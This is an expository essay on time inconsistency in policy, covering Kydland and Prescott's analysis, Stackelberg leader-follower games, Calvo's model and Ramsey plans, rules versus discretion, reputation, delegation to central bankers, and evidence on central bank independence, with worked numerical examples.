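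Without random shocks, the central bank would need only two forecasts to estimate how inflation responds to them. It could publish 0 and observe inflation of 1, then publish 1 and observe 1.5. Assuming a linear relationship, it would infer a response of 0.5 and publish 1.6 from then on. With shocks, its estimate will have some error. If it estimates the response at 0.8, it will publish 1.0 and have a loss of 0.425, which is worse than the 0.40 from simple retraining.

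Suppose monthly inflation has a standard deviation of 1 around its average. To estimate the response with a standard error of 0.1, the bank would have to publish each of the two forecasts for 200 months. If it used 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1, two months of each would be enough, but the loss in each month with a forecast of 10 would be 9.2. Large changes in the forecast might also change the response itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention a model by António Góis and colleagues in which inaccurate predictions reduce people's trust in the forecaster, and so change how they react.

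More data can't correct an equation of the wrong form. If inflation responds weakly to low forecasts and strongly to high ones, a straight line fitted to forecasts of 0 and 1 will be misleading at 1.6, however precisely the bank has estimated it. Lin and Zrnic showed that when data are scarce, using a somewhat wrong equation can still beat searching without an equation, because the error from limited data shrinks much faster with one. Songkai Xue and Yuekai Sun suggest choosing the model that does best in the worst case across a set of responses close to the estimated one. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that in experiments this method kept the loss low even when the estimated response was badly wrong.

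Past data are often no substitute for experiments. A bank that has always published a forecast of 2 can't tell whether the forecast has any effect, like a controller that has always used the same feedback rule. A lender that has always used the same model has a similar problem, because applicants with the same characteristics have always received the same prediction. Celestine Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that the effect of predictions can be recovered if the institution recorded them and had assigned them partly at random, and also in some other cases, for example when the model gives only a few distinct answers, such as "high risk" and "low risk".

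Experiments with real institutions are rare. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that an institution sees only the response to the model it has deployed, and that borrowers may take years to change their finances before they apply again. Most studies therefore take a real dataset and add an invented rule for how people respond. These studies can test whether an algorithm works at a given sensitivity, but don't measure how sensitive real borrowers or drivers are.

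## Why does the best plan stop being best, and can it still be computed?

In the flood plain example, the government wanted to abandon its best plan once the houses were built, even though it had correctly predicted what the households would do. Kydland and Prescott showed that the same problem arises in most situations where people act on the policies they expect. A two-period model is enough to show why.

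### The missing term

Suppose a government taxes oil companies' profits at rate u1 in the first period and u2 in the second. The companies choose how much to drill in the first period, d1, and how much to produce in the second, d2. New wells pay off only later, so drilling depends on both taxes:

d1 = D1(u1, u2),
d2 = D2(d1, u1, u2).

The government wants to make social welfare S(d1, d2, u1, u2) as large as possible. If it has discretion, it sets u2 in the second period, when the wells already exist. It raises the tax until a small further increase would bring no net benefit:

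∂S/∂u2 + (∂S/∂d2)(∂D2/∂u2) = 0.

The first term is the direct value of a higher tax, such as extra revenue, and the second is its effect through current production. A government that commits to both taxes at the start uses a longer condition:

∂S/∂u2 + (∂S/∂d2)(∂D2/∂u2) + (∂D1/∂u2)[∂S/∂d1 + (∂S/∂d2)(∂D2/∂d1)] = 0.

The added term is the effect of the later tax on earlier drilling, multiplied by the value to society of a little more drilling, both directly and through later production. A government with discretion reasonably leaves this term out because its second-period choices cannot change how much the companies drilled in the first. But the companies took the expected later tax into account when they decided how much to drill.

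Kydland and Prescott were writing during an energy crisis, when some people wanted to tax away the oil companies' "excessive" profits. Supporters argued that the tax would not affect past decisions. Kydland and Prescott agreed, but objected that companies, expecting governments to reason this way again, invest less in new supplies.

The two conditions give the same tax if the companies don't respond in advance (∂D1/∂u2 = 0) or if a small change in drilling wouldn't affect welfare. Otherwise, the best plan includes a second-period tax that the government will not want to set when the time comes.

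This argument for rules differs from the one Milton Friedman made in 1948. Friedman favored fixed rules because governments don't know how large the effects of their policies will be or when they will occur. The government in Kydland and Prescott's model knows both. They wrote that the reason policymakers should not have discretion is "not that they are stupid or evil". A government with discretion considers how its decision will affect the entire future, but it ignores how people's expectations of that decision affected their earlier choices.

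The government's preferences don't change either, since S is the same in both periods. This differs from the case economists already knew, in which a plan can break down because each generation wants something different from the last. The government and its citizens need not have different goals. In *A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations and the Feasibility and Desirability of Stabilization* (Kydland and Prescott, 1980), the problem remains even if the government cares only about the welfare of a representative citizen. The only remaining conflict is that people value public services but would each prefer not to pay taxes.

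### Inflation with nothing to show for it

Kydland and Prescott's main example uses a Phillips curve like Lucas's, in which only unexpected inflation pushes unemployment below its normal rate. Suppose the government's loss is

½ × inflation² − 4 × (inflation − expected inflation).

The number 4 combines the effect of surprise inflation on unemployment with the value that society places on lower unemployment.

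A government with discretion takes expectations as given. At an inflation rate of 1%, another small rise adds 1 per point to the loss through higher inflation but subtracts 4 per point through lower unemployment, so raising inflation is worthwhile. The two effects balance at 4%, so the government chooses that rate. People can work this out, so they expect 4%. Because inflation matches their expectations, unemployment stays at its normal rate, and the loss is 8.

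A government that can commit knows that people will expect whatever it promises. It can't surprise them, so it promises zero inflation and has a loss of zero. Each point of promised inflation would raise expected inflation by a point, which adds 4 to the loss. This corresponds to the missing term in the two-period problem, and it exactly cancels the reduction of 4 that tempts a government with discretion.

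The table shows the loss for each combination of expected and actual inflation.

| | People expect 0% | People expect 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Government delivers 0% | 0 | 16 |
| Government delivers 4% | −8 | 8 |

If people believe the promise of zero inflation, the government gains 8 by breaking it once. If they don't believe it, keeping it leaves the government even worse off, because inflation below what people expected raises unemployment. In both columns, delivering 4% is better for the government by 8. The example leaves out concern for reputation and the option of handing the decision to a central bank that dislikes inflation more, either of which may change this calculation.

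The problem grows with how much the government wants to push unemployment below its normal rate. If it cared twice as much, the 4 would become 8, inflation would be 8% and the loss would be 32, but unemployment would be no lower. If it had no wish to go below the normal rate, the term would vanish and discretion would produce zero inflation. The criticism therefore applies only to governments that aim for less unemployment than the economy can sustain.

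### An earlier result about leaders and followers

Control theorists found the problem before economists made it famous. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the leader-follower idea in 1934 for competition in a single period. According to Basar and Olsder (1980), Chen and Cruz in 1972 and Simaan and Cruz in 1973 brought a multi-period version into control theory.

*Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games* (Simaan and Cruz, 1973) used a discrete-time example to show that the leader's best strategy at the start may no longer be best if the leader recalculates later, according to *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Lü, Ma and Wang, 2026). Kydland and Prescott's article appeared four years after Simaan and Cruz's, though Kydland had already described the same inconsistency in 1975, in work on games with one dominant player.

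A recent example shows how little the result requires. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Stackelberg Stopping Games*, consider a sponsor who funds a project and a developer who carries it out. Either of them can end it. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the payoffs depend only on when it ends:

| Project ends at | Sponsor gets | Developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Date 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Date 1 | 6 | 2 |
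| Date 2 | 4 | 5 |

If the sponsor promises to fund the project until date 2, the developer expects 5 from staying and 3 from leaving, so it stays. But at date 1 the sponsor would get 6 by stopping and only 4 by continuing, so it would rather stop. A developer who foresees this expects only 2 from staying and leaves at once, and the sponsor gets 1 instead of 4. The example has no uncertainty or discounting, and neither side's preferences change. The sponsor gets 3 less only because it remains free to stop at date 1.

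### Can control theory find the best plan?

Kydland and Prescott rejected control theory for economic planning. They stressed that the method would fail even if the controller accounted for how a new rule changes behaviour, so their objection went beyond economists' use of inaccurate equations for behaviour.

Bellman's procedure of working backwards treats earlier decisions as settled at each step, as a government with discretion does. In the inflation example, a controller that works backwards will therefore still arrive at 4%, even with a perfect model of people's expectations.

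But the controller can keep Bellman's procedure if it changes the list of things that count as the state. QuantEcon's *Stackelberg Plans*, an online lecture in computational economics, sets out the method for linear models with quadratic objectives. Let z be the ordinary state, such as the capital stock, and let x be a decision that agents base on what they expect. The condition for the agents' best response links x today to x tomorrow and to policy. Rearranged to give tomorrow's x, it can be stacked with the equation for z:

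(z(t+1), x(t+1)) = A·(z(t), x(t)) + B·u(t),

where A and B are matrices of fixed numbers. This has the form of an ordinary control problem, and the controller solves it in two steps:

1. It pretends that it has inherited the starting value x(0), and uses the standard linear-quadratic method to find the best plan and its value for every possible x(0).
2. It picks the x(0) that gives the highest value.

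The second step is needed because agents choose x(0) freely when they hear the plan, rather than inheriting it. The controller can't choose x(0) for them, but it can choose a plan that makes the desired x(0) their best response.

Kydland and Prescott found much the same fix. In a footnote to their 1980 chapter, they reported having shown that Bellman's principle of optimality holds again if policy must justify the decisions private agents have already made. A later government may then choose the best continuation only among those that fulfil what people were led to expect. They also wrote that they could not yet compute the best tax plan under uncertainty.

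So their 1977 conclusion holds for control theory as economists then applied it, with a controller that re-optimises from the ordinary state at every date, but not for the mathematical tools themselves.

### Calvo's model

Guillermo Calvo's 1978 model is small enough to show the whole calculation. In it, people find money convenient, and up to a point they are better off holding more of it, measured by what it can buy. Holding money is more attractive when prices are falling. A government can make prices fall by withdrawing money from circulation, but it has to raise taxes to do so, and the taxes distort people's decisions.

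QuantEcon's *Ramsey Plans, Time Inconsistency, Sustainable Plans* gives a linear-quadratic version. Let π(t) be inflation between one period and the next, and μ(t) the growth rate of the money supply. If each extra point of expected inflation makes people hold 1% less money in real terms, then

π(t) = ½π(t+1) + ½μ(t).

Substituting the same equation for each later period gives

π(t) = ½μ(t) + ¼μ(t+1) + ⅛μ(t+2) + …

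Inflation today therefore depends on money growth in every later period. With QuantEcon's numbers, welfare in each period is

1 − 0.5π − 1.5π² − μ²,

where the last term is the cost of the taxes. If taxes did no harm, the best inflation rate would be about −16.7% a period.

If a government commits to one rate of money growth μ forever, inflation equals μ and welfare is 1 − 0.5μ − 2.5μ². The best rate is −0.10, so the government withdraws 10% of the money each period. This raises welfare by 0.0250 per period compared with constant prices.

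Now suppose that a different government holds office in each period and chooses only its own μ. Its choice enters current inflation with a weight of one half. The remaining weights of ¼, ⅛ and so on apply to inflation in earlier periods, which a government now in office can no longer affect. It therefore counts only half of the benefit of withdrawing money but bears the full cost of the taxes:

½ × (−0.5 − 3π) − 2μ = 0.

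If every government reasons like this, μ and π both equal −0.071, and the gain is 0.0230 per period. Without commitment, governments would not keep to the higher rate of withdrawal, because a government that expected all its successors to withdraw 10% would itself withdraw only 6.4%.

In this case, a government without commitment still gets 92% of the gain from the best constant rate. If the taxes were ten times as costly, it would get 78%. Even when a model is certain to have time inconsistency, the resulting loss can therefore be fairly small, and a controller has to calculate the loss to know its size.

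### A plan that changes over time

A government that can commit need not choose a constant rate. To find the best path, we can turn the inflation equation around:

π(t+1) = 2π(t) − μ(t).

Inflation now plays the part of the extra state x. With a discount factor of 0.85, which means that next period's welfare counts for 85% of this period's, the Bellman equation is

J(π) = max over μ of [1 − 0.5π − 1.5π² − μ² + 0.85·J(2π − μ)].

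Because the coefficient on π is 2, any nonzero inflation rate would double every period if the money supply stayed constant. Such a path solves the equation, but people have no reason to expect it. The method allows only plans that keep inflation from exploding, and under those plans the promised inflation rate is also the rate that follows from future money growth.

Sargent and Yang (2025), in *Machine Learning a Ramsey Plan*, computed the solution. (Economists call the best plan under commitment a Ramsey plan, after the mathematician Frank Ramsey.) The value of starting with inflation π is

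J(π) = 6.805 − 0.758π − 4.699π²,

which is highest when π is about −0.081. The government therefore starts by promising deflation of 8.1% and then follows the rule μ = 0.0645 + 1.5995π:

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money growth | −6.5% | −9.0% | −10.1% | −10.5% | −10.8% |
| Inflation | −8.1% | −9.7% | −10.3% | −10.6% | −10.8% |

The plan becomes stricter over time because a withdrawal in period 3 also lowers expected inflation in periods 0, 1 and 2, while a withdrawal in period 0 helps only in that period. Spread evenly over time, the gain is 0.0254 per period, hardly more than the gain from the best constant rate.

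Sargent and Yang started with a general-purpose optimiser rather than the Bellman equation. They gave it a formula for welfare and a list of money growth rates for 40 periods, all set to zero, and it improved the list in small steps. They then ran regressions on the resulting path. Next period's inflation was an exact linear function of this period's, but money growth was also an exact linear function of its own previous value, so they couldn't determine from the path alone which of the two better described the state. They settled the question with an argument by Roberto Chang, who had noticed in 1998 that many different future paths of money growth produce the same inflation today. The promised inflation rate is all people need to know about the future to decide how much money to hold.

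### Why later governments have to honour the promise

Calvo's model has no capital and no shocks, so governments in periods 0 and 3 face the same physical circumstances. Yet under the plan, the government withdraws 10.5% of the money in period 3 and only 6.5% in period 0. A rule based only on current circumstances could not produce both numbers. Economists call such a plan *history-dependent*, and in this model the relevant history is the inflation rate that earlier governments promised.

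A government in period 1 inherits a promise of 9.7% deflation. If it could ignore the promise and start afresh, it would announce 8.1%, and its gain per period would rise only slightly, from 0.0252 to 0.0254. But if people knew that every government would start afresh, they would not believe any promise of stricter policy later, and the gain would fall to 0.0230.

The conditions for the best μ show exactly what the later government has to honour. Without commitment,

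μ(t) = −0.125 − 0.75π(t).

With commitment,

μ(t) = −0.125 − 0.75π(t) + 0.588μ(t−1),

where the last term is zero in the first period. This is the missing term from the two-period problem in another form. The 0.588 is ½ divided by 0.85. The ½ is the weight of today's inflation in last period's inflation, and the division by 0.85 is there because last period's welfare counts for more from the point of view of the date when the government made its plan. A government that re-optimises sets the last term back to zero, as though nobody had ever relied on a promise.

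Albert Marcet and Ramon Marimon developed this idea into a general method, *recursive contracts*, from the 1990s on. Their controller carries forward a Lagrange multiplier instead of the promised outcome. The multiplier measures how much the controller would gain if it could loosen its past promises slightly, and it starts at zero because the controller has promised nothing yet. In Calvo's model with these numbers, the multiplier is four times last period's money growth. The method also works for problems that are not linear-quadratic, and it doesn't require working out in advance which promises can be kept.

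The same kind of variable gives a short proof that inconsistency is normal. Lü and colleagues consider a standard class of linear-quadratic games in which the leader wants to keep the state close to zero with little control effort. Suppose the leader could restart at any date without wanting to change the plan. Every restart sets the multiplier on past promises to zero, so the multiplier would have to be zero at all dates. Their equations then imply that the leader never acts and that the state is always zero. This is a contradiction unless the state starts at zero, so in all other cases the leader must at some date want to change the plan.

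Michael Woodford proposed the *timeless perspective* to avoid giving the first period special treatment. The controller adopts the rule it would have wanted to commit to long ago, and behaves from the start as if it already had promises to keep. In Calvo's model, the controller would withdraw 10.8% of the money in every period, including the first. Sargent and Yang (2024), in *Ramsey Plan for Calvo's Model*, identify this rate as the limit the best plan approaches.

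The timeless rule is the same at every date, so a government can't excuse a deviation by saying that a new plan has just begun. But the rule gives up the easy first periods, and its gain of 0.0249 is slightly below the 0.0250 from a constant withdrawal of 10%. A later government that is free to choose would still prefer to start again at 8.1%.

### Commitment can hurt the other side

In Calvo's model the government wants what the household wants, so both gain if it can commit. QuantEcon's lecture on leader-follower plans works through a case where the leader and follower have different interests. Two firms sell the same good at a price of 10 − 2 × (total output). Each starts with an output of 1, and changing output by v in one period costs a firm 120v².

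If neither firm can commit and both decide afresh each period, each earns profits with a present value of 133.3. If one firm can announce its whole future output first, it earns 150.0 and the other 112.7. The leader gains 16.7, the follower loses 20.7 and their combined profits fall by 4.0.

The leader's plan is again inconsistent. QuantEcon finds that a leader allowed to start again would produce less than it had announced. This is probably because the threat of high output discourages the follower from expanding, but once the follower has stayed small, the leader would rather produce less and get a higher price. The follower has no such reason to change its plan, because it faces an ordinary control problem once it knows the leader's plan.

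Showing that a controller would benefit from commitment therefore does not show that it should have it. A dominant firm that can commit may use that ability against its competitors, and the same mathematics describes this case and cases where commitment is desirable.

### Policies that nobody will want to revise

A controller that can't bind itself can instead look for a rule that is best today if everyone expects the controller to keep using it. Kydland and Prescott defined consistent policy this way for problems without a final date. In Calvo's model the consistent policy is the withdrawal rate of 7.1%, and in the inflation example it is 4%. In control theory, Simaan and Cruz introduced the corresponding *feedback solution*, in which the leader moves first within each period but can't bind itself for the next.

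This calculation is hard when time is continuous and shocks arrive constantly. Researchers had derived equations for the solution by cutting time into short steps and letting the steps shrink, but had not proved that this procedure converges. Lü and colleagues derived the same equations a different way. Their leader uses a rule that sets its action in proportion to the current state, and the follower chooses its best response to the whole rule. They then treat the leader at each instant as a separate player and look for a rule that none of these players wants to depart from.

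They also proved that, under certain conditions, the equations have exactly one solution over any finite period. These conditions hold, for example, in a system with one state variable and one action for each player, where the follower's action doesn't affect the size of the shocks. Earlier proofs needed restrictions such as a sufficiently short period. The result makes policy without commitment easier to compute, but doesn't recover the gains that commitment would bring.

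When a leader can commit to a rule that reacts to the state, rather than to a fixed timetable, finding the best rule is still a largely unsolved problem in continuous time. Such a rule changes the follower's incentives, because the follower knows that its actions will affect the state and therefore what the leader does. The leader can exploit this, but the best rule then depends on both the action it prescribes and how strongly it reacts to the state. Lü and colleagues report that mathematicians have long considered these solutions very difficult to analyse, and that it is mostly unknown when the relevant equations have solutions.

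Carrying promises forward also works outside linear models. Zhang and Zhou let the leader track the payoff that the follower can expect from the rest of the game, and Bellman's method then works again for the leader who commits. In the sponsor's case, the promise to carry forward is an expected payoff of more than 3 for the developer, since he would otherwise have left at date 0.

The sponsor can meet that requirement without promising to fund the project to the end. If she commits to stop at date 1 with probability p, the developer expects 5 − 3p and stays if p is below two thirds. The sponsor expects 4 + 2p, which approaches 5.33 as p nears two thirds, compared with 4 from a firm promise to continue. Randomising can therefore be better than committing to a certain action, which never happens when a controller steers a passive system.

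But if the developer leaves whenever he is indifferent, a probability of two thirds is too high. Any lower probability can be improved on slightly, so the sponsor has no best plan, though she can get as close to 5.33 as she likes. Zhang and Zhou show that these jumps in the follower's response can also eliminate the exact solution for a leader without commitment. They restore a solution by assuming the follower responds a little randomly, so his behaviour shifts gradually as the leader's policy changes. When the randomness is small, the result is nearly a solution of the original game.

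For linear-quadratic models like Calvo's, a controller can compute the best plan with the tools that Kydland and Prescott thought unusable. The calculation assumes that the promise made in period 0 will still bind in period 3. A government that reruns the program in period 3 without that requirement will get 8.1% deflation instead of 10.6%, and the calculation can't prevent it from acting on the new answer.

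## What makes a controller's promise believable?

People will believe a promise if they can see that the controller either can't break it or would lose by doing so. In the inflation example, a government that has promised 0% gains 8 by delivering 4% once people have formed their expectations. To be believed, it can pass a law that binds it to the promise, put its reputation at stake, or hand the decision to someone who would gain less from breaking the promise.

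### Binding rules

Fischer points out in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy* (1988) that Milton Friedman's case for fixed rules had a logical weakness. A government with discretion can follow any rule that would stabilise the economy and still be free to change course. Time inconsistency answers this objection, because a promise of low inflation works only if people know that the government won't change course.

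Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough for everyone to notice when a policymaker departed from them, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years.

The delay removes the surprise. Suppose people fix their wages for a year at a time. If Congress votes today for 4% inflation starting in two years, everyone will have renegotiated by then, so the vote brings a loss of 8 and no fall in unemployment. Congress does better to vote for zero inflation. But the delay has to last longer than the decisions that people base on the policy. An oil well may produce for 20 years, so a profits tax that starts in two years still applies to most of the income from wells that companies have already drilled.

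Rules can also work badly when something unforeseen happens. Britain's Bank Act of 1844 strictly limited the notes the Bank of England could issue without gold backing. Fischer describes how the Bank exceeded the limit in several later crises by lending freely, and how Parliament typically indemnified it afterwards. That may have been the right response each time, but it gave bankers reason to expect that the limit would not hold in a crisis.

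Kydland and Prescott recommended that the money supply grow at a constant rate until economists understood the business cycle better. This rule has a similar drawback, because it keeps prices steady only if people spend their money at a predictable rate. *Rules vs discretion monetary policy*, a Cato Institute article, shows that this rate rose unevenly in the United States over three decades. Constant growth would therefore probably not have kept prices perfectly stable, though at 2% or 3% a year it would have avoided the inflation of the 1960s and 1970s.

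A model from Barro and Gordon (1983), *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, lets us calculate how much a government loses by following a fixed rule instead of a flexible one. In the inflation example, each point of surprise inflation was always worth 4 to the government. Suppose instead that it is worth 2 in half of all years and 6 in the other half, and that the government learns which kind of year it is only after people have formed their expectations. With discretion, inflation is 2% or 6% and the average loss is 6. A fixed rule of 0% has a loss of zero. The best flexible rule sets inflation at −2% or 2% and has an average loss of −2. The flexible rule therefore reduces the average loss by 8 compared with discretion, and the fixed rule reduces it by 6.

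Now suppose a surprise is worth 2 in nine years out of ten and 22 in the tenth, which might be a war. The average is still 4, but discretion now has an average loss of −10 and does better than the fixed rule. A flexible rule does better still, with a loss of −18, but it requires 2% deflation in every ordinary year, which Barro and Gordon call "biting the bullet", so that people keep expecting zero inflation on average. The legislature would also have to define an emergency in advance, and Rogoff notes in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy* (1986) that some economists think it is virtually impossible to foresee every kind of problem.

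*"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey 2003) gives a separate argument for accepting some rigidity. Stokey thinks that many of the worst policy mistakes come from incompetence or interest-group pressure, not from time inconsistency. She models a country in which far-sighted and short-sighted governments alternate at random. People can't be sure which kind they will get, so even a far-sighted government has to distort its policy to offset the damage. If short-sighted governments are common enough, a simple rule is worthwhile because it greatly restrains them and changes a far-sighted government's policy only a little.

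All of this assumes that the legislature can't repeal the rule. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* gives bank bailouts as a counterexample. Congress could ban them, but in a crisis it would face overwhelming pressure to pass a new law, as it did in September 2008. Banks know this and take more risk. *Time Consistency* suggests making the promise less painful to keep, for example by requiring banks to hold enough capital to absorb their own losses. On the flood plain, this would mean a building code that limits flood damage to 35 instead of 100. The government would not spend 40 on a levee to prevent damage of 35, so households would believe its refusal to build one.

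### Reputation

A government that can't bind itself may still keep its promises so that people will believe it later. In Barro and Gordon's model, people expect the promised inflation rate as long as the last period's inflation matched their expectations. If it didn't, they expect the discretionary rate of 4% for one period and then trust the government again. Their distrust is rational because, when people expect 4% inflation, the government's best choice is to deliver it.

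Suppose the government has promised an inflation rate of π. If it breaks the promise, its best choice is 4%, which lowers its loss this period by

½(4 − π)².

Next period its loss is 8 instead of ½π². With a discount factor of 0.9, the government keeps its promise if

½(4 − π)² ≤ 0.9 × ½(16 − π²).

Since 16 − π² is (4 − π)(4 + π), dividing both sides by ½(4 − π) leaves 4 − π ≤ 0.9(4 + π), or

π ≥ 4 × 0.1/1.9 ≈ 0.21.

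The government can't sustain a promise of zero inflation, because it would gain 8 by breaking the promise and lose only 7.2. It can sustain 0.21%, at a loss of about 0.02 per period, so reputation works almost as well as a binding rule here. For a less patient government, with a discount factor of 0.5, the lowest sustainable rate is 1.33%. Barro and Gordon expected high inflation in wartime partly because governments are less patient then.

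If distrust lasts two periods, the government loses 8 × (0.9 + 0.81), or about 13.7, by breaking a promise of zero inflation, so it can keep that promise. Longer distrust always looks better in this model because the government never breaks its promise, so nobody has to carry out the threat.

That is no longer true if people can't tell whether high inflation was deliberate. Stokey discusses work by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe on a central bank that can either fix the growth of the money supply or peg its exchange rate. People see a change in the exchange rate at once, but in the model they can't observe money growth and have to infer it from inflation, which also depends on chance. They must therefore withdraw their trust whenever inflation passes a threshold, which sometimes punishes a central bank that kept its word. For this reason, a central bank that can't commit may prefer to peg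 the exchange rate, even if that makes inflation somewhat more variable.

A reputation is also useful to a government only if there are later periods. If everyone knows when the last period will be, people will expect 4% inflation in that period whatever the government has done before. The government then has nothing to lose by inflating in the period before that, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. Several economists avoided this conclusion by assuming that people are unsure what kind of policymaker they face, so that one who is tempted to inflate may pose as tough for a while. Rogoff found that such models are sensitive to small details, such as whether the tough type is a person who particularly dislikes inflation or a robot that never inflates.

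### Too many believable promises

Chari and Kehoe (1990), in *Sustainable Plans*, worked out exactly which policies reputation can support in a model of taxes on savings. Suppose savings of 100 grow to 125. Once people have saved, the government can take all 125 without affecting how much they saved, and use the money to lower a tax on wages that discourages work. People who foresee this save nothing. A government that could commit would tax the 125 at 20%, the highest rate at which people still save, because it leaves them with the 100 they put in.

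A *sustainable* plan specifies what the government will do after every possible history of past policy, and neither the government nor the public ever wants to depart from it. The worst sustainable plan in this model is the one in which people never save because they expect the government to take everything. Chari and Kehoe proved that a path of policies and savings is sustainable if and only if it meets two conditions. First, people's choices must be best for them given the policies. Second, at every date, the government must do at least as well by continuing as by taking the largest one-off gain and then living with the worst sustainable plan forever. If the government is patient enough, it can sustain even the policy it would have chosen with full commitment.

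But it can also sustain many worse policies. In the inflation example with a discount factor of 0.9, one period of distrust supports every constant rate from 0.21% to 4%, and permanent distrust supports every rate from −3.2% to 4%. Rogoff showed that the range widens further if people respond to a broken promise by expecting more than 4%. Economists can compute the whole set of sustainable outcomes, as in QuantEcon's *Credible Government Policies*, but they can't tell from the calculation which outcome will occur.

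Barro and Gordon assumed that the government announces the best sustainable inflation rate and that people go along with it. Rogoff saw no compelling reason to expect this. Each person is only trying to forecast inflation, and millions of people would have to settle on the same forecast and the same response to a broken promise. He concluded that it was too early to rely on reputation in place of legal or institutional limits.

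### Delegation

In 1985 Rogoff proposed that the government appoint a *conservative central banker*, who cares more about inflation than society does. In the example, a banker who gives inflation five times its normal weight will choose 0.8% inflation instead of 4%. If every year were alike, the government should appoint the most conservative banker it could find. But when the value of surprise inflation varies from year to year, an extremely conservative banker responds too little in the years when a response would help most. If that value is 2 in some years and 6 in others, five times the normal weight is best.

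Carl Walsh suggested in 1995 that the government could instead appoint a central banker with ordinary preferences, under a contract that cuts the banker's pay for each point of inflation. In the example, the penalty should be worth 4 per point, the average value of a surprise. The banker then sets inflation at the value of a surprise minus 4, which is the best flexible rule.

| Arrangement | Inflation when a surprise is worth 2 | Inflation when a surprise is worth 6 | Average loss |
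|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2% | 6% | 6 |
| Fixed rule | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Conservative central banker | 0.4% | 1.2% | −0.4 |
| Contract | −2% | 2% | −2 |

Appointing a conservative banker loses most of the benefit of responding to events. The contract keeps all of that benefit, but the government has to know the average value of a surprise and enforce the penalty. A government that wants more inflation before an election could dismiss a conservative banker, or tell a banker under contract that it won't reduce her pay. Both arrangements therefore work only if interfering would hurt the government.

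People may also doubt that the appointment has changed anything. *Credible Reforms* (Xandri, 2016) studies a government that has made a reform to remove its temptation to break promises. The government could keep complete discretion if people believed in the reform, but it has to give up some to win their trust if they doubt it.

### Do independent central banks have lower inflation?

Inflation in the United States averaged 5.2% a year from 1965 to 1989 and 2.0% from 1990 until the late 2010s, according to Money and Banking. Over the same decades, many governments made their central banks independent and gave them legal objectives. But low inflation may have had other causes. WAIFC, an association of financial centres, mentions globalisation and the Great Moderation, a long period of unusual economic stability that began in the 1980s. Both helped keep inflation low in some countries whether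 or not their central banks were independent.

In 1993, economists including Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared countries using indices of central banks' legal independence. As Bolhuis and colleagues explain, a country's laws rarely change, so these comparisons mostly show differences between countries that also differ in many other ways. A public that hates inflation may demand both an independent central bank and low inflation, in which case the law itself could have little effect. The indices are also imprecise. Eijffinger and de Haan, in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* (2026), found striking differences between them for some central banks, although most of the indices are based on the same original one.

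Changes in the law within a country are better evidence. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque (2025), in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, studied reforms in 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. They found that greater central bank independence made monetary policy more disciplined and more credible, measuring credibility by how close inflation came to its official target. Larger reforms took ten years to have their full effect on discipline, and reforms had more effect in countries that had not reversed earlier ones. A reform equal to the average worldwide change between 1990 and 2020 raised credibility by 6% after ten years, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026). This gain is modest, and part of it may still be due to whatever led governments to pass the reforms.

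Eijffinger and de Haan report that most recent studies of legal changes also link greater central bank independence to lower inflation. The IMF's *Central Bank Independence and Monetary Policy Effectiveness in the Middle East* (2026), which also covers Central Asia and the Caucasus, found the same link, which had strengthened over time.

A government can put pressure on its central bank without changing the law. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, therefore looked at 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies since 2000 and identified those with political motives. Long-term inflation expectations rose only when a politically motivated appointment brought in a governor with unorthodox views. This fits the theory of delegation, in which people care about what the new governor will do. But governments may be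 more likely to replace a governor when the economy is already in trouble, so any such comparison has to allow for that.

After 2016, 35 reforms increased central banks' legal independence and 7 reduced it, according to IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt. But political support for that independence may be weakening. In a speech in May 2026, Schnabel, a member of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, called political attacks on central banks deeply disconcerting. She cited Jerome Powell, who spoke at his last press conference as chair of the Federal Reserve about "legal attacks" on it.

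### Did central bankers behave as the theory predicts?

Chatelain and Ralf find it implausible that central bankers systematically want more inflation than is good for the economy, and they collect similar objections from others. Alan Blinder complained that Barro and Gordon had ignored obvious causes of high inflation in the 1970s, such as the Vietnam War and two oil shocks. He added that Paul Volcker and Margaret Thatcher both brought inflation down, painfully, without giving in to the supposed temptation to inflate. The Bank of England was not independent when Thatcher did this. In 1983, John Taylor noted that society had found ways to keep its promises in other cases of time inconsistency, and asked why governments would fail to adopt zero inflation if its advantages were so obvious.

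The Volcker and Thatcher disinflations are good evidence that discretion need not lead to high inflation. They are consistent with the theory of reputation, in which a patient government can keep inflation close to zero. But the theory also allows inflation of 4%, so it can't explain why inflation fell when it did. Ideas about commitment may have mattered more afterwards. *Modern macroeconomics in practice*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, calls time inconsistency a major influence on central banks and fiscal policy over 30 years. This is compatible with Blinder's point, because inflation targets and many central bank independence laws came after the disinflations he describes.

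The critics' other complaint is about the word "rule". In 1993 Taylor proposed that the Federal Reserve set its interest rate, in percent, at

1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap + 1,

where the output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. With inflation at 2% and output at its normal level, the interest rate is 4%. If inflation rises to 4%, the interest rate rises to 7%, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation. This is active stabilisation. According to Chatelain and Ralf, Friedman had used "rules" for policies that ignore the state of the economy and "discretion" for those that respond to it. In their view, Taylor brought back what economists used to call discretion under the name of its opposite. They quote Jörg Bibow, who wrote that when economists rediscovered the usefulness of discretion, "the notion of rule got the credit".

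This fairly describes how economists' advice changed. Kydland and Prescott recommended constant money growth and constant tax rates for the time being, and Taylor's rule prescribes neither. But the Macmillan textbook chapter *Should Policy Be Conducted by Rule or by Discretion* explains that whether a policy responds to events is separate from whether the controller has committed to it. Time inconsistency is an argument for commitment, and a controller can commit to a rule that responds to events, such as the flexible rule that sets inflation at −2% or 2%.

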